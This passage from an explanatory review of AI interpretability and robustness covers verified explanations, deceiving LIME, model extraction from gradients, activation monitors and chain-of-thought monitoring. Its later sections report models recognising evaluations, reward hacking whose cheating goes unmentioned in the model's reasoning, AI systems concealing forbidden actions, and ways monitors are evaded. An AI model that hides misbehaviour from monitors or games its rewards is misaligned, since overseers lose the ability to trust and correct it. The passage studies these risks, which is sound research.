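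*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, covers a whole model instead of one input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained small networks to tell a handwritten 5 from a 6. They made every pixel black or white and allowed only a patch of 20 pixels to vary. For one image of a 5, they found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel in the patch that was enough for the network to output "5". The only counterexample made all 20 pixels white, and the network labelled it "6". The researchers had chosen pixels that they expected to distinguish the two digits, so a person might agree with the new label.

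### The cost of being exact

The researchers used small patches because the number of explanations can grow exponentially. Suppose 40 facts, grouped into 20 pairs, are all true, and a decision stands as long as at least one fact in each pair is true. There are 20 flipping sets, one for each pair. But an explanation takes one fact from every pair, so there are 2²⁰ explanations, about a million.

Most methods for neural networks therefore look for a single explanation. They start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time. At each step, a verification program searches for a change to the freed features that would reverse the answer, and the new feature stays free only if the program proves that there is none. The result depends on the order in which the features are tested. In the reading example, freeing the thread first means that the author has to stay fixed, and vice versa.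 The program can't test the two separately and free both, because changing them together can reverse the answer even though changing either one alone can't.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) timed this process on image classifiers in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. For a network with 17 million parameters, one explanation of a CIFAR-10 photograph took about seven hours on average and kept around 731 of the 1,024 pixels fixed. The verification program had 60 seconds for each question, and whenever it ran out of time, the pixel went into the explanation. It never found a reversal in these runs, so all of those pixels were included because the program ran out of time.

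Their alternative lets the undecided pixels vary along with the freed ones, which makes reversals easier to find. On average, across only three photographs, it took about an hour and 50 minutes per photograph, found reversals involving 467 pixels and left 266 undecided. The test allowed changes eight times as large as those the network was trained to resist, which partly explains why so few pixels could vary safely.

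*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids exact verification. Its method calculates a cautious upper limit on how far changing a whole group of pixels could move the model's scores, and leaves the group out of the explanation if even that much movement could not reverse the answer. The method produced explanations for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, where exact methods are impractical. Any change that reverses the answer must still alter at least one pixel in the explanation, but the explanation may include pixels that play no part in any reversal.

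*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that these methods will improve as verification programs do, but that such programs are still limited for state-of-the-art models. Even a fast method might not help a person much. An explanation that consists of 70% of a photograph gives an engineer little idea where to look for a fault.

### Approximate explanations can change or mislead

Most explanations in everyday use have no guarantee, and some are unstable. Suppose a score is the larger of two measurements, 1.00 and 0.99. The input gradient is 1 for the first measurement and 0 for the second, so an explanation based on the gradient gives the first all the credit. If the measurements change to 0.99 and 1.00, the score is still 1.00, but the second gets all the credit. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that an attacker could exploit this kind of instability in image classifiers by making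 a slight change to a picture that kept the label the same but greatly changed the explanation.

A model's owner can also deceive the people who examine it. LIME, a popular explanation tool, hides parts of an input in many combinations, records how the model responds and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to manipulate LIME and a related tool called SHAP. Their method works because the artificial inputs these tools create often look different from real ones. A dishonest lender, for example, could refuse real applicants because of their postcode but judge artificial applications by debts alone. LIME would then report that the model relied on debts. An exact explanation would expose the lender, because a change of postcode could reverse a real decision.

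An approximate explanation is still useful as a lead to test. For example, a saliency map might suggest that a road-sign model relies on the houses behind a stop sign. An engineer can cover the houses in the photograph and run the model again. If the answer changes, the engineer has found a fault, whether or not the map was faithful. Even if only one lead in ten is right, an engineer who tests one lead a minute will find a fault about every ten minutes. But an explanation with nothing suspicious in it is poor evidence that the model has no faults, because the tool may have missed them.

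### Models built around named concepts

Developers can build a model with named intermediate steps instead of explaining an opaque model afterwards. A concept bottleneck model first estimates properties that people understand, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. If the last step is a weighted sum, a user can see how much each property contributed.

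Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tested an inherently interpretable model on film music in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* The model rated each clip on seven musical qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and used those ratings to predict eight emotional ratings, such as tension and tenderness. The researchers compared it with two opaque models and with adversarially trained versions of both, training every model ten times from different random starting points. Their attack made small changes to the input, in up to 1,000 steps, to push the predicted emotional ratings as far as possible from the correct ones.

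The attack increased the concept model's errors much less than those of the opaque models, and about as much as those of the adversarially trained ones. On unaltered clips, the concept model was slightly less accurate than the opaque models. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the correct ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the opaque models and 0.67 and 0.66 for their adversarially trained versions. It was therefore about as accurate as the adversarially trained models, but training it did not require generating attacks.

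One of the opaque models had the same seven-number bottleneck but no named concepts to learn, and it was still fragile, so a narrow layer alone does not explain the concept model's robustness. The extra data might explain it, since the concept model learned its musical qualities from a collection of 5,000 clips, while the opaque models were trained only on the training portion of a 360-clip collection. A fairer comparison would include an opaque model that learned to predict the musical qualities as a side task, without using them to calculate emotions. If that model were just as robust, the extra data, rather than the readable design, would explain the robustness.

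The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the test set has only about 36 clips and the significance test appears to treat the 36 clips in each of ten runs as 360 independent observations. The changes may also have been audible. Hoedt and colleagues estimate a signal-to-noise ratio of 32 to 37 decibels, and listeners in earlier work could moderately perceive changes at about 40 decibels, even though the noise is quieter at that ratio.

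Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measured how easily an attacker could reverse a decision by altering the concepts themselves. Sridhar trained a concept model to recognise 15 species of bird from 312 attributes, such as beak shape and wing pattern. The model's last step was a weighted sum, so Sridhar could calculate the distance to a different answer much as we did for the loan. In the simplest case, this distance is the gap between two species' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weights. The average distance was 0.46, with each attribute running from 0 to 1. A change equal in length to moving one attribute by about half its range could therefore switch the model's answer to another species.

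Sridhar also proposes a defence, called SPECTRA, which rewards the model during training for larger distances.

| Strength of the defence | Accuracy | Reported distance to a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |

The abstract pairs a distance of over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2 percentage points, but these come from different settings. At the strength that produced the distance of over 4,200, accuracy fell by 10.6 points.

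The largest average distance, 4,250, is also impossible. Each of the 312 attributes lies between 0 and 1, so no two images can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model gives two images different answers, we can change its answer for one by moving that image's attributes to those of the other, a distance of at most 17.7. The model is right on 61.6% of images across 15 species, so it can't be giving every image the same answer, and its true average distance can't exceed 17.7. Even 14.3 is close to that limit, so it probably overstates the protection too.

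An attacker normally changes the photograph, not the attributes directly. If L is the most that the attributes can move per unit of change in the pixels, Sridhar proves that the change needed in the pixels is at least the change needed in the attributes divided by L. Multiplying the change needed in the attributes by 30 therefore guarantees more protection for the photograph only if L grows by less than a factor of 30. Sridhar shows two attacked photographs that fool the ordinary model but not the defended one. These results are encouraging, but two examples are too few to settle the question.

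The two studies may seem to disagree about whether readable models are robust, but they tested different things.

| | Hoedt and colleagues | Sridhar |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate the emotions in film music | Name the species of a bird |
| Named concepts | 7 | 312 |
| What changes in the main test | The model's input | The concept scores |
| Measure | Increase in error | Distance to a different answer |
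| Comparison | Opaque and adversarially trained models | The same design with the defence |

Sridhar's results show that a concept layer can be fragile, but not that it is more fragile than the unnamed features of an ordinary network, whose last layer is often a weighted sum too. The music study's comparison is more relevant, but it covers only one task and one attack, and the extra data may have caused the result. Together, the two studies are a reason to test readable models separately for robustness, but they don't support a general rule that such models are safer or more vulnerable.

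### Using explanations during training

If explanations can identify features that a model shouldn't rely on, developers might train the model to stop using them. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, tried this with ResNet-18. They first trained the network normally and applied LIME to its answers. They then marked a feature as suspicious if it met any of three conditions:

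- LIME gave it great importance, but a well-trained reference network did not support this
- the network's output was very sensitive to it, again without support from the reference network
- its importance varied a lot when the researchers altered the image slightly

They hid the suspicious features, penalised the network for being sensitive to them and trained it on adversarial examples. They then recalculated the explanations and repeated the process. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.01, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.06% to 71.41%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 23.06% to 41.96%.

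The gains are large, but explanations may not be responsible for them. The method includes adversarial training, and penalising large gradients improves robustness even without explanations. Wang and colleagues compare their network with an ordinary one, but not with one that had only adversarial training. A better test would also run the whole method with the suspicious features chosen at random. If random features worked equally well, LIME's explanations would not have contributed to the gains.

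Under a simple one-step attack, the improved network averaged 87.15% accuracy on images with added noise, blur or bad weather, but only 72.59% on clean CIFAR-10 images attacked at the same strength. Damage to the images should not make an attacked network more accurate, so the two tests probably differed in some way that the paper does not explain.

Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum size for a successful attack, but the derivation treats the network's sensitivity to suspicious features as zero, although they assumed only that it was small. Small sensitivities can add up. Suppose 1,000 suspicious pixels each have a gradient entry of 0.01, and the entries for all other pixels add up to 1. If an attacker can change every pixel by the same amount, the total sensitivity is 11, but the formula includes only the 1 from the other pixels, so it would overstate the safe distance by a factor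 of 11.

The method also relies on the reference network, another opaque model, to determine which features are relevant. If both networks had learned to recognise stop signs by the houses behind them, the method would count the houses as relevant and miss the mistake. A person could notice it by looking at the explanations, but would have to examine far more images than is practical.

### Looking for faults inside language models

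Image maps and a short list of concepts would be of little use for the airline's customer-service agent, because its faults could involve anything customers write about. For language models, researchers instead try to interpret activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model works.

Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, were one of the main hopes for interpretability, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for them on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explained that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and would judge its methods by whether they helped with specific safety problems. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic, where researchers were studying whether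 a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being evaluated. Activation steering, a simple method that adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters for dependability because good behaviour in tests is useful evidence only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere. If the airline's agent follows the refund rules whenever a conversation looks like a test, it could pass 3 million trials and still break the rules with real customers. Engineers could use steering to suppress the part of its activations that marks a conversation as a test. If the agent then began to break the rules, they would have found a fault that more of the usual trials would have missed.

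*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

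Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the translation tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the misbehaving model's training data.

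The benchmark provides better evidence that explanations help find faults than ratings of their clarity do, because the agents had to find a fault that was known to exist. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and the investigators know there is something to find. In a real audit, finding nothing could mean either that the model is sound or that the tool missed a fault.

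The descriptions may also be wrong. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true or readable. If the first copy always wrote "Paris" for activations about Rome, the second could learn the code and still rebuild them, but a human reader would be misled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which suggests that they don't mostly rely on such codes. An auditor would still need to check an important finding in some other way, as these researchers did.

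Other tools that interpret activations also produce errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The older version averaged measurements from many positions in a text, some of them very noisy. The new one groups similar activations, largely discards the groups that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

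On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change similar to DeepMind's (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how networks work, and now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the team is concerned people will be able to learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

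Lindsey thinks the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. A rough calculation shows that such a monitor would have to be very accurate to work on its own. Suppose one in 100,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In 10 million actions, it would catch 90 harmful ones, miss 10, and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Blocking every flagged action would stop a lot of legitimate work, and people who reviewed the alarms first would have to check about 1,100 for each harmful action they found.

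The same monitor could be valuable as one of several layers of protection. It could select the 1% of actions that most need a closer look and pass them to a slower, more accurate check. A monitor that reads activations is most useful for harmful actions that leave no sign in a model's written reasoning, since a text-only monitor would miss them.

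## How transparency can weaken a system

A tool that helps engineers find and repair a model's faults can also help attackers with access to it find faults to exploit. Developers may also train a model to make its visible reasoning look good, which can teach it to hide its faults instead of correcting them. Even an accurate explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer.

### What explanations reveal to an attacker

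Suppose the lender explains each applicant's score by sending them its input gradient. For the formula 3a − 4b, the gradient is always (3, −4), so one explanation reveals both weights. Someone who saw only scores would need two queries. In general, one gradient reveals every weight of a linear model with d inputs, while scores alone take d queries, or d + 1 if the model has a constant. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and found that one query with a gradient was as effective as 784 queries without one.

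Reporting a probability instead of a score does not hide the weights. If the model converts its score to a probability f with the usual S-shaped curve, each entry of the gradient is the weight multiplied by f(1 − f). The applicant at (2, 1) has a score of 2, so f is about 0.88 and the gradient is about (0.315, −0.42). Dividing both numbers by f(1 − f), about 0.105, gives the weights 3 and −4 again.

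Networks with a hidden layer take more work. A smaller version of the lender's network has the score max(0, 7a − b) − max(0, 4a + 3b). While an applicant's debts are less than seven times their income, both terms are active and the gradient is (3, −4). Once the debts pass that point, the first term is zero and the gradient is (−4, −3). The difference between the two gradients is (7, −1), the weights of the first unit.

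Milli and colleagues' algorithm looks for such jumps along a line through the inputs, recovers one unit from each jump, and then works out the signs. They prove that for a network with h hidden units, the number of queries grows roughly as h log h, however many inputs there are. The proof requires that no unit's weights can be written as a combination of the others'. Gradients reduce the number of queries needed because they contain much more information than scores. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. A query that returns only a score supplies one number, but a query that also returns the gradient supplies 785, so 100 queries could in principle be enough.

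The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, so Milli and colleagues tested those by training a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. A copy of a small convolutional digit classifier needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy with gradients and 1,000 without them. For two larger image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. When the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little. Averaging each gradient over several noisy versions of the image, a common way to reduce noise in saliency maps, gave almost no protection against copying.

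These experiments assume a company that returns a full gradient on request. A lender that wrote only "your debts are too high" would reveal much less. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, lists later methods of copying models, but warns against ranking them against one another because each study assumes a different kind of attacker.

An attacker with a copy of the model can search for adversarial examples without the owner seeing or limiting the attempts, and then try the best ones on the original. Explanations can also expose people in the training data. Cresswell cites studies in which attackers used explanations to work out whether a particular record was among the training examples. Developers can reduce this risk by adding random noise during training, but the noise tends to make explanations less faithful.

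### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

An applicant with a score of −1 who knows the lender's formula can see that hiding just over £2,500 of debt would get them the loan. An honest applicant could use the same knowledge to decide how much debt to pay off. The lender cannot reveal the formula to honest applicants without also revealing it to dishonest ones, but it can check the debt figure, which protects it even if everyone knows the formula.

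In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. Publishing a design lets outsiders find its faults. When NIST was choosing a new encryption standard between 1997 and 2000, it published the 15 candidates, and outside cryptographers found weaknesses in several of them before it decided.

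Openness has exposed false claims of robustness in machine learning too. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences against adversarial examples. Seven of them mainly made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partially. A company that had kept such a defence private could have gone on trusting it until a criminal broke it.

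The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, because a model has no short key that its owner can replace after a leak. Cryptographers also aim for designs that withstand an attacker who knows everything except the key, and nobody knows how to build a large neural network to that standard. Secrecy can therefore delay an attacker, though it barely helps the lender, whose formula takes two or three queries to recover. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, copying a convolutional classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs took about 10,000 queries without gradients and 100 with them, and an owner is more likely to notice the larger number.

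Whether disclosure is worth the risk depends on what the owner discloses. Releasing a model's weights helps attackers most, because they can then compute any number of gradients, and the owner can't recall the file. This can also endanger other models. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues used open-weight language models to find text that also weakened the safeguards of some closed ones. But researchers benefit greatly from open weights too. Gorton and Lewis could look for superposition in adversarially trained image classifiers only because other researchers had made them available.

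An owner has more control over explanations, and can limit how many each user receives or how detailed they are. Test results reveal still less about a model's workings, yet publishing them can lead to repairs. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' services that guessed people's gender from photographs, using only the services' answers. The services were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini later found that the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first study had not tested had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. The comparison suggests that publicity prompted the repairs, though five companies are too few to be sure.

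Published results can also point attackers to a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Security researchers usually tell the developer first and publish later to allow time for a fix. This delay works less well for learned models, which may take longer to repair than ordinary code, and it doesn't protect copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

### Training a model on its visible reasoning

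Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often have another model monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. One such decision is whether to use the monitor's verdicts in training.

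Suppose a developer rewards a model with 1 point for each programming task that appears to be solved. Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, while cheating succeeds 90% of the time. To discourage this, the developer takes away 1 point whenever a monitor flags cheating. The monitor flags 80% of the cheating that the model mentions in its reasoning, but only 10% of the cheating that it doesn't mention.

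| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheating that the reasoning mentions | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheating that the reasoning does not mention | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Without the penalty, training encourages cheating but gives the model no reason to hide it. Adding the penalty makes hidden cheating earn the most reward. Honest work would earn more only if the monitor caught more than half of the hidden cases.

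A small Google run that trained directly on the model's reasoning shows the effect. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of the model's cheating that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. In a comparable run whose training did not take the reasoning into account, such words stayed about as common.

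If we treat the 26% rise as a rise in the number of cheats, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the visible cases would have thought the model was improving. The run was not part of any released model, so the figures show that the effect can happen but not how large it is in Google's products.

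Keeping the monitor out of the reward avoids this problem, but the developer then loses a way to correct the cheating the monitor finds. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose another way to correct it. When the monitor flags an attempt, the training program directs whatever the model learns from it into a separate set of parameters instead of penalising it, and the developer deletes those parameters after training. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports that deleting these parameters reduced or stopped the cheating while the model kept its improvement on the intended tasks. The method could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed. The main experiments used simple monitors and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so we don't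 know how well it would work on a leading model.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that uses no monitor and rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. For example, if a reader thinks four answers are equally likely and the reasoning makes one of them certain, the reasoning has supplied two bits of information. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. But a model that chose its answer by cheating and then wrote a convincing false argument for it could also score well, because reasoning can carry information about an answer without giving the real reason for it.

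Training pressure is only one reason written reasoning can be unreliable. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested whether models mentioned using hints placed in the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance. It found that the leading models of the time had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

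That reassurance has weakened. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reported on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are declining. The technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are declining faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes one of the findings. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

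The same news report says that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this is still hard for them when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend. Models that predict text better after their initial training can solve harder problems without writing out steps, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call the ability to solve problems without written steps and the ability to control reasoning imperfect proxies for how hard a model is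 to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence that models that predict text better tend to be more capable without written steps.

These findings limit what developers can achieve by leaving a model's written reasoning alone during training. This removes the pressure to hide misbehaviour, but a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may leave a monitor little to read. In that case, greater capability has reduced transparency even though developers did not misuse transparency in training.

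Showing a model's reasoning to customers can also give a company a commercial motive to make it polite and presentable, and training for that may make the reasoning less honest. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly because it wanted to avoid shaping that text through training so that its staff could monitor it. Giving users less transparency may therefore preserve more for the developer, but users then have to trust the developer to check the reasoning.

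### When explanations make people less careful

An accurate explanation can make its reader worse at noticing mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the lender's formula. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether participants could see its weights, but kept its predictions the same.

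People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its behavior better, so it was more transparent by the standard of simulatability. They did not follow its good advice more closely. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment's odd details.

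Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied explanations of an AI's individual answers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI adviser was about as accurate as they were, so a team combining the strengths of both could do better than either alone. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

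When explanations lead a reviewer to approve more of a system's decisions, the reviewer can make fewer mistakes in total but let through more of the harmful ones. Suppose the airline's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 100 are wrong. Without explanations, a reviewer rejects 90 of the 900 correct refunds and approves 40 of the wrong ones. Explanations then raise the reviewer's approval rate by five percentage points for correct and wrong refunds alike, so the reviewer rejects only 45 correct refunds but approves 45 wrong ones. Total mistakes fall from 130 to 90, but the reviewer, whom the airline hired to stop wrong refunds, lets five more of them through.

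A trial with medical staff gave a milder result. In 2023 Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Explanations therefore did not clearly make the bad advice more or less harmful, even though they showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

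Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Results did not differ significantly between experiments in which the AI explained its output and those in which it didn't. All the studies used older AI systems, and people may respond differently to the fluent explanations that current language models write.

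Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave a wrong route. People relied less on wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to verify. A link to the fare rule the agent applied would help the airline's reviewer in this way, but a fluent paragraph about why the customer deserves a refund would leave the reviewer with just as much to check.

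The reviewer also needs to know when the agent is unsure. Cresswell warns that tools such as LIME explain a model's answer without taking its uncertainty into account, so a clear explanation of an answer that is little more than a guess can give users false confidence.

### How general the conflicts are

Cresswell argues that side effects like these are pervasive. The paper looks for cases in which a method for improving one of five properties (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty) makes another worse. Cresswell claims to find harm in both directions for all ten pairs, but the paper gives examples for only 19 of the 20 directions. It has no example of a method for improving fairness that makes explanations worse.

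Even a complete set of 20 would not show that harm is the typical result, because Cresswell looks only for harmful interactions. Suppose researchers had published 30 studies for each direction, of which 27 found a benefit and three found harm. Someone who looked only for harm would still find three examples in every direction. Cresswell acknowledges that beneficial interactions exist.

The survey supports the narrower conclusion that a developer who changes one property should measure the others too. Cresswell recommends that developers rank the properties by importance before they build a system, and judge each side effect by its likelihood and severity. The airline might accept slightly less detailed explanations but not a small increase in wrong refunds.

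*Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why conflicts arise. It describes each goal as a requirement for invariance, meaning that a model's behaviour should stay the same under certain changes. Robustness requires stable behaviour when the surroundings change, and privacy requires it when one person's record is added to the training data or removed. Explainability requires a model to ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. But a model can become more accurate on the original data by using any pattern that helps, including patterns it should ignore to meet these goals.

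Binkyte and colleagues think developers can soften many conflicts by working out which patterns in the data reflect real causes. They illustrate this with simulated data on whether patients return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects both laboratory results, which are a legitimate basis for a prediction, and insurance type, which is not. Some measurements reflect only how a particular hospital keeps its records. Adding noise to every input made predictions less accurate, yet an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance from the other data. A model that used a causal diagram to drop the unwanted inputs did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A model that used only part of the causal knowledge, but was trained on data from several hospitals, did best at a hospital outside its training data.

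The simulation shows that the idea can work, but its design favours the causal model. The researchers wrote the causal diagram that generated the data and then gave the same diagram to the model. They also measured explainability as the share of the variation in predictions that comes from causally justified inputs, so a model restricted to those inputs is bound to score well. Developers seldom have a complete diagram, and Binkyte and colleagues accept that a wrong one can lead a model to ignore inputs it should use, and that some conflicts may have no solution.

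Their account fits conflicts over which function a model should learn. For example, a road-sign model that learned the shape of a stop sign rather than the houses behind it would be both more robust and easier to explain. The account helps less with conflicts over who receives information and how they use it. If the hospital's causal model is a weighted sum of laboratory results, one gradient still reveals every weight, and a busy doctor may still accept the model's mistakes.
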